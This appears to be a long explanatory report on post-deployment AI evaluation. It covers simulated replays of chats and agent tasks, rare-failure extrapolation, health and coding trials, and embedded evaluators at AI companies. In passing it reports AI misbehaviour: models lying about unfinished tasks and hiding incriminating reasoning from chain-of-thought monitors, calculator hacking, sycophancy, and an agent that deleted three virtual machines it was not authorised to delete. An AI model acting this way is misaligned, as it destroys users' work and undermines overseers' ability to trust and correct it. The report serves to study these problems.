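These results are strong evidence that replayed chats contain fewer of the usual signs of a test. They don't prove that the model behaves exactly as it would in use, because two of the measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions. This has become a more serious problem with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra still wrote much more about being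 evaluated than Sol did, so its true awareness of tests may be even higher than its writing suggests.

Many of the simulation's graders rely on the chain of thought too. A grader can more easily tell that a model has lied about finishing a task if the model admits in its chain of thought that the task is unfinished. If models stop writing these admissions, both the forecast and the check after release could miss the same lies, and the two numbers would still match.

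### Simulating agents that use tools

A chat reply is easy to regenerate because the model only has to write text. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet, often hundreds of times in one task, and the files it worked on last month may have changed since then. OpenAI also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage the simulation is supposed to predict.

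OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with another language model. When the agent runs a command, the simulator produces the result the real tool would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of online services.

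To check how realistic the results were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different model might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. In the equivalent check for GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

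OpenAI has used the method to assess the risks of models that its own staff use. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the model would more often do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI saw a similar increase in this behaviour when it monitored real internal use. This supports the simulation, though some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of the same model.

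OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with Astra and found about half as many flags for serious misalignment as with Sol. The drop could well reflect a real improvement, but part of it might be due to Astra's less revealing chain of thought, since monitors use the chain of thought to spot misbehaviour.

### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations to replay. To see what outsiders could do without them, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to the models ChatGPT used at the time, and users agreed to have their conversations published.

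In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. The forecasts were surprisingly informative given the age of the data. In the main paper's comparison, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the rewritten replies showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use.

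Some forecasts were much less accurate than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 5% of the WildChat forecasts missed the real rate by more than a factor of about 11. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting. WildChat contains little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to AI. In the six categories most closely tied to such work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

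Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a certainty, the error roughly tripled.

The biggest problem for outsiders is that they can't check their forecasts, because the real rates are private. WildChat works reasonably well for OpenAI's models, but Sheahan and Carroll could establish this only because they work at OpenAI. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. Its advantage is that anyone can test models from several companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, but they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge and acknowledge that it may have been biased towards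 OpenAI's models.

### What a replay leaves out

The simulation regenerates one reply at a time, and no real user answers it. If a new model is a little more flattering, a user might respond by confiding more, and the conversation could become seriously unhealthy by the twentieth message. A replay of old conversations would show only the slightly more flattering reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but that result may hold only for the average rate in these 20 categories and not for harms that build up slowly.

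OpenAI also left a lot of traffic out of the sample: temporary chats, conversations with attached files, people who had opted out of data use, business customers on its Enterprise plan, and everything that other companies build with its models. Even for the remaining ChatGPT users, a forecast does not always match what they will see. For example, the rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) are for the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in the product because other safeguards block some bad replies.

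New abilities are a further problem because nobody has yet had the conversations they will make possible. If a company gives its chatbot access to users' bank accounts for the first time, it has no old requests to move money that it could replay. A trial with a small group of users would provide some, though people may become more ambitious or more careless as they get used to the feature.

Finally, the method cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments, which is too high to catch a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

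### Extrapolating to rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate risks at a much larger scale than the test itself. Because a model's answers vary, a query that gets a safe answer in a test might still get a harmful one once in a million tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A test that finds no harmful answers can still be informative, because some queries will have come much closer to producing one than others.

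The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. According to a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

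log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n queries, roughly one will score in the top 1/n, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ to estimate the riskiest query's score.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. Evaluators could thus have predicted a serious problem from a small test in which every answer was safe.

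To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts for several of Anthropic's Claude models from up to 1,000 queries and compared these forecasts with the results for up to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, but some of the others were much further off. Across all the settings for the riskiest query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Underestimates give a false sense of security, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

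They also tested whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives an average error of 0.05 for the predicted probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model. But these averages include questions on which the bad behaviour had already appeared in the small test. Where it had not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

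Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release will come from the same distribution as the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. The forecasts can also vary by chance because they rest on only ten queries. The researchers expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has verified this, and they never checked their forecasts at more than 1,000 times the size of the test. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

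OpenAI's simulation estimates how common a behaviour will be in ordinary conversations, while Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst of a very large number of queries will be. A developer could use both, for example by replaying ordinary chats to forecast how often a model will lie about its work, and extrapolating from failed attacks to judge whether an attack will eventually succeed.

Newer methods need fewer samples to estimate small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create a less safe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. Pernice and Aranguri used a related method on a small model, Qwen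 3 4B, and needed about 30 times fewer samples than if they had asked the model repeatedly. With both methods, evaluators still need to test the right queries.

### Why the check after release matters

A forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 can be proved wrong by real use, unlike a score of 96% on a set of difficult prompts, which makes no claim about real use. OpenAI measured the real rate with the same graders and published both numbers, which showed that the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. With only the forecast, readers would have believed that calculator hacking was nearly gone. The error also led the researchers to the faults in their simulated environment.

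Because the researchers registered their forecasts in advance, they had less freedom to choose a flattering comparison. They had named the previous model's rate as their main baseline before they knew it would be hard to beat, so they had to report that their forecasts did not improve on it. Readers of summaries may still miss this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but leaves it out.

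OpenAI has not managed to repeat the check for every model. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, by July OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

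A developer that changes its measurements with every release, even for good reasons, could keep publishing forecasts without finding out whether they were right. It could avoid this by running the old graders, unchanged, alongside the new ones. It should also publish the previous model's rate beside each forecast, so that readers can see whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same. Because the conversations are private, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what happened unless it lets an independent evaluator run the old graders.

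## How can effects on people and organisations be measured?

Failure rates and forecasts describe what a system produces. That output affects a patient or a company only if it changes what somebody does and the change makes a difference. Evaluators have to examine each step, from the model's output to the human decision to the outcome, because success at one step doesn't establish success at the next.

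In Nairobi, a clinician named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she credits an AI tool that checks her work with helping her to catch it. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The tool seems to have helped the child get care, but nobody can rerun the visit without it, and a single case can't show how often the tool helps, changes nothing or distracts people.

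An accurate answer to a health question can be unsafe, for example if it gives precise details that could help someone harm themselves. It can also be safe but useless, because the patient can't understand it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, makes both points. It cites a review of more than 760 evaluation papers, which found that researchers concentrate on accuracy and neglect safety and usefulness.

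Good advice can fail to affect a decision because a busy doctor ignores it. A better decision may not improve the patient's health either, since many people who visit a clinic with a cough will recover whatever the doctor prescribes.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

To measure an effect, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the system. The table compares four common methods.

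| Method | How it works | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | The average effect of access on any outcome the researchers record | Whether the effect would be the same elsewhere or with a later version |
| Trial within a product | A company gives a random group of users a different version | Small differences between versions, often within days | Slow effects, and anything that happens outside the product |
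| Staggered introduction | Some sites get the system before others | The effect at the early sites, if they would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest | Whether they really would have followed that trend |
| Field testing | Recruited people use the system for realistic tasks | How people use, misread and react to it | What they would have done without it, unless there is a comparison group |

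Randomisation works because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Researchers still have to choose what to randomise. If a doctor uses a tool for every second patient, she may apply what it teaches her to the others too, which would hide part of the effect. In clinical trials, researchers therefore often randomise clinicians rather than individual patients. This makes the estimates less precise, because patients of the same doctor aren't independent, and neither are conversations with the same user.

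Most such trials compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. The result depends on both the quality of the tool and people's willingness to use it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs that result, but can't tell from it alone which of the two to improve.

Trials within a product are cheap to run and can include millions of people. Their weakness is usually the outcome they measure, because a company can most easily record votes, clicks and time spent. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on measures of that kind.

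### A worked example of staggered introduction

Suppose a chain of clinics introduces an AI assistant at half its sites in March and plans to extend it to the rest in September. Reviewers check a sample of visits for clinical errors in February and again in June.

| | February | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the tool | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Clinics without the tool | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
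| Estimated effect | | | −3 points |

Errors fell by five points at the clinics that had the tool, but they also fell by two points at the clinics that didn't, perhaps because winter had ended and staff were less rushed. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all five points to the tool.

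The estimate assumes that errors at the first group of clinics would also have fallen by two points without the tool. This is called the parallel trends assumption. Suppose managers started with the clinics that had the keenest staff, and errors there would have fallen by four points anyway. The true effect would then be only −1 point. Nobody can check the assumption directly, but evaluators can see whether errors in the two groups rose and fell together in the months before March. Choosing the order of the clinics at random would be better still, because it would make the rollout a randomised trial at little extra cost.

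The estimate can also be wrong because staff who move between clinics carry new habits with them, or because a tool that changes how clinicians write their notes changes how many errors reviewers find. Chance adds further uncertainty. If reviewers check 1,000 visits per group each time, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −8 to +2 points. With 10,000 visits per group, it narrows to between −4.5 and −1.5. The real uncertainty is greater in both cases because visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other.

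### Field testing and ARIA

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines model tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field tests, in which ordinary people use an application under realistic conditions. NIST published a plan for the pilot in August 2024. The pilot's scenarios included a meal planner and an assistant that could discuss television series but had to avoid spoilers.

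Testing the same application in all three ways can help to explain a failure. A meal-planning app might account for allergies in every prepared test but miss a nut allergy that a real user mentions halfway through a conversation about something else. Field testers can also report whether they trusted the answer. But people who plan a meal for a study don't have to eat it, so ARIA's field tests provide better evidence about use than about outcomes. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on field studies.

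### Health: clinicians' errors and patients' recovery

One widely used hospital tool was less accurate than its developer had reported. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered American hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier 63% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

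At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it would have raised alerts for 18% of all patients. To estimate how often an alert could have given clinicians new information, Wong and colleagues counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not promptly received antibiotics. These patients made up only 7% of sepsis cases. The study didn't measure whether alerts affected survival, but alerts that seldom add to what clinicians already know are unlikely to affect it.

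Research on Njeri's tool, AI Consult, has gone further along the chain. The tool runs at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they make the decisions.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout that gave an AI decision-support tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from 1 March to 18 April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment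 errors than those without it.

These are relative reductions. According to Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that the error rate fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. That is a large improvement, but by the panel's standards about half of patients still received flawed treatment.

The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't record the answers would look worse than one who did, and the tool prompts clinicians to record more. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes and not in the care. The panel's doctors also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this tends to hide differences between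 groups, so it probably didn't create the result.

When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. An AI judge may favour notes that another AI influenced, especially when both models come from the same company. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Korom and colleagues found much less evidence of an effect on patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients.

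#### Why good alerts changed few decisions at first

Penda could measure whether the alerts changed what clinicians did because it also ran the tool for the comparison group, logging the alerts without showing them to clinicians. In the early weeks, both groups finished about 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts was making little difference. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed champions at each clinic, and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

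The effect on errors followed the same pattern. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower among clinicians with the tool, which was indistinguishable from no effect. During that month Penda both made the tool faster and prepared the coaching, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the later improvement. The improvement came without a better model, so a company that tested only the quality of the alerts would have missed most of what determined their value.

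#### The later trial of patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

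Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failure was more common with the tool before adjustment and less common after it, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but neither shows a clear effect.

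The trial also has data on each link of the chain:

- Output: Experts reviewed the advice that came with 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of it as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.
- Decision: Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought that the clinicians' choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Even so, the AI group's records more often contained an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.
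- Outcome: The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure or in patients' satisfaction.

The tool may still help patients. The results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. The earlier study also ended only four days before the trial began. If any of the control group had used the tool in that study, what they learned would have further narrowed the gap between the groups.

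The organisation may have saved money. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. Agweyu and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, and it leaves out the other costs of running the tool, so it justifies investigating savings but does not yet prove them.

None of this contradicts Njeri, because a tool could save a few children with heart defects and still have no visible effect on the average patient's recovery after two weeks. To learn about such cases, researchers need a much larger trial or a study of that condition.

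### Software: from faster coding to finished products

METR's first trial of AI coding tools ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. This is one reason to be careful with surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them, including those at Anthropic that METR criticised.

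METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 but regards these results as very weak evidence of how much.

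The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

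Randomisation can't correct for developers choosing which tasks to submit, because it happens after they have chosen. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on half of her work and 80% on the other half, for an average saving of 45%. If she submits only the first half because she doesn't want to do the rest without AI, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

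Measuring how long tasks take has become harder too. Some developers work on something else while an agent finishes the first task, so it isn't obvious which hours to count. Others choose different tasks or write more documentation when they have AI, and hours per task don't measure the value of these changes.

METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for a short, intensive experiment. It could set all developers the same tasks, which would stop them from withholding any but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. That would reduce developers' selection of which tasks to include, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less precise because developers differ so much.

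#### More code, somewhat more software

People can finish a task faster without producing something that others use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The first generation completed lines as people typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside them, and the third worked alone on assigned tasks.

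Using all three generations was associated with the following increases:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Releases rose by 30%, which is substantial, but lines of code rose to about 17 times the earlier level, so a measure close to the model's output can be very misleading. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. More new apps were appearing, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

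The researchers explain the shrinking gains as a bottleneck. People still have to review code, decide what to release and deal with what goes wrong. The economic measure of how easily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25 between AI output and human effort. A value that low means that the two mostly need each other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights for AI-assisted coding (A) and human review (H), output is:

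output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%. To raise output further, the company would have to speed up the review.

These developers chose when to adopt AI, so the study isn't a randomised trial. People may take up a new tool just as they start a big project, when they would have produced more code anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Comparing with the previous year avoids the risk of counting people who use AI privately as non-users, but other changes between the two years could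 be mistaken for effects of AI.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. That is much smaller than Demirer and colleagues' 180%, but the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate what happens to people who adopt all three kinds of tool, including recent agents, while the *Science* study estimates the gain from the amount of AI-written code its classifier detected. Neither figure is enough to predict a company's profits, because several steps lie between coding gains and profit.

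### Wellbeing: what the OpenAI and MIT study can show

Researchers usually have to measure wellbeing by asking people how they feel, because it has no obvious output that can be counted the way software releases can. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined an automated analysis of more than three million conversations for emotional cues, a survey of over 4,000 users, and a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people.

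Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

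The trial didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot, so it can't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may talk to it more. The random assignment supports conclusions only about the effects of voices and subjects. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. That last comparison is partly observational, because people chose how heavily to use the chatbot.

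The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. If everyone had become less lonely over the four weeks, the researchers couldn't have told whether ChatGPT was responsible. To measure the effect of use itself, researchers could give a random half of willing participants a daily time limit and follow both halves for several months. Some people would ignore the limit, but the groups would still be comparable as long as the researchers counted everyone in the group they were assigned to.

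Conversation analysis alone can't answer this question either, because it counts signs of attachment without following what happens in the rest of someone's life.

### Linking data that different organisations hold

In each of these studies, researchers had to combine records that are usually kept separate. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments do this more widely, by connecting three kinds of data and then linking the results to particular safeguards.

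| Kind of data | Who usually holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and use of models | The host, which runs the model on its servers | The volume of requests from each industry |
| Use of applications | The company that built the application | The share of requests about medical problems or job applicants |
| Incidents and impacts | No single body; governments, researchers and others gather it from reports, surveys and statistics | Injuries, job losses or reports of discrimination |

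A model's host is not always its developer. For example, Mistral built Mistral Large, but Microsoft also hosts it on its own servers. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, there is no outside host to ask.

One kind of data can be hard to interpret on its own. If complaints about unfair hiring software double in a year, the software may have become more biased, or twice as many employers may be using it. Data from hosts and application companies would help distinguish these explanations. They might also show that many employers depend on the same model, in which case an applicant it treats unfairly could be rejected by all of them.

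Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin with voluntary requests for small datasets, and use legal powers where they need complete coverage. The UK's Office for National Statistics can already require businesses to answer certain surveys. Voluntary reporting is quicker to arrange, but companies with unfavourable data may be less likely to take part.

Companies have reasons besides their users' privacy to resist sharing data. Figures on how much each industry uses their systems could show rivals where to find customers. A company that has to report how many accounts it closed for misuse may also be tempted to look less hard for misuse. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that separate stores of data may limit monitoring in health too.

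Linking data isn't enough to establish causes, although Stein and colleagues hope it will reveal them. If incomes grow faster in regions that use more AI, for example, this may be because prosperous regions adopt it first. Linked data would be most valuable for finding staggered introductions that have already happened. The host knows when a new model reached each application, the application company knows which clinics switched it on and how often clinicians followed its advice, and the clinics know which patients recovered. By combining this information, they could make the kind of comparison in the worked example above without setting up a trial. The proposal comes from a 2024 position paper that doesn't test such a system, so the system's costs and benefits remain uncertain.

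### What if the model has already been replaced?

The main objection to outcome studies is that they take too long. Agweyu and colleagues' trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and enrolled its last patients that July. By the time the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models. The researchers describe their result as a "temporal benchmark", not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. METR's first trial also went out of date. Within about eight months of its end, METR believed that developers were benefiting more from AI.

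The objection is right about the exact numbers, and nobody should quote the 19% slowdown as the effect of current coding tools. But many of these studies' findings concern people and organisations, which change more slowly than models. At Penda, experts already approved of 92% of the advice behind red alerts, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. A better model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but it couldn't do much about clinicians not following good advice. Demirer and colleagues found that effects weakened in the same way with both autocomplete and agents, so the bottleneck outlasted at least one generation of tools.

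Their study also shows the value of measures that can be used across versions of a system. Commits and releases mean roughly the same thing whichever tool a developer uses, and the definition of a patient's recovery doesn't depend on the model, so researchers can use these measures to compare old and new systems. This works less well for measures close to the output. For example, if agents split the same work into more commits, the count rises even though no more work has been done.

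Another reply is to run a standing trial, in which at any given time some randomly chosen clinics or users lack the tool or keep an older version, while everyone else gets updates. Evaluators wouldn't have to design a new study for each release, and every new model would have a comparison group from its first day. The groups should rotate so that nobody goes without a useful tool for long. Keeping a group without AI becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit grows, and METR's experience suggests that people may refuse to join it. Comparing each version with the one before would be more acceptable, but even a long series of small improvements wouldn't show that the tool was better than no tool.

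Speed would then depend mostly on follow-up. A trial needs about 11,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5%, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so it could enrol both groups in about three weeks if every visit counted. At the rate Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients, with individual consent and active follow-up, it would take about six months. An organisation that already records outcomes for all its patients, and has permission to use those records, could plausibly finish such a trial before its supplier replaced the model.

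## What access and independence do evaluators inside AI companies have?

Developers hold most of the evidence discussed so far, including logs of real conversations, records of training and the results of unpublished tests. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account of it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let embedded evaluators work in their offices and use some internal systems. The agreements determine what the evaluators can learn and publish, and Anthropic's agreement with METR is much broader than OpenAI's appear to be.

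### What embedding adds

METR, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR could test the model directly, but it relied largely on OpenAI's answers for facts about the company.

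Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model has three main limits. Two are evaluation awareness and the danger of harm before release. The third is that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

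An embedded evaluator can get around some of these limits. It can question versions of a model saved partway through training (checkpoints), compare a written safety policy with what engineers do, and look at what a model did during real work inside the company rather than in a test. It can also learn from conversations with staff, whereas an outsider sending written questions can only ask about problems it has already thought of. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but each of its points is sound.

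Anthropic compares embedding evaluators in an AI company to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners inside it. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to the French technology site Clubic. Bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas an AI company chooses its embedded evaluators and negotiates what they may see.

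### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. The first step of his plan was to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

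That phrase is imprecise, because employees of the same company can have very different access. In October, METR wrote more specifically that an independent experimenter should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

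During the negotiations, both companies sought tighter terms that would give them significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. An unnamed person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Conflict over publication is hard to avoid because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a new training method might explain why a model has started to deceive its users and also be worth a great deal to a competitor.

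### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team has office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

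Evaluators still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but could also hide something important.

- Customer data may be private, and contracts may restrict its use. Without it, METR can't read the conversations that would show how Claude behaves with the public.
- Legal privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers. If lawyers direct the internal inquiry after an incident, some of its findings may become privileged.
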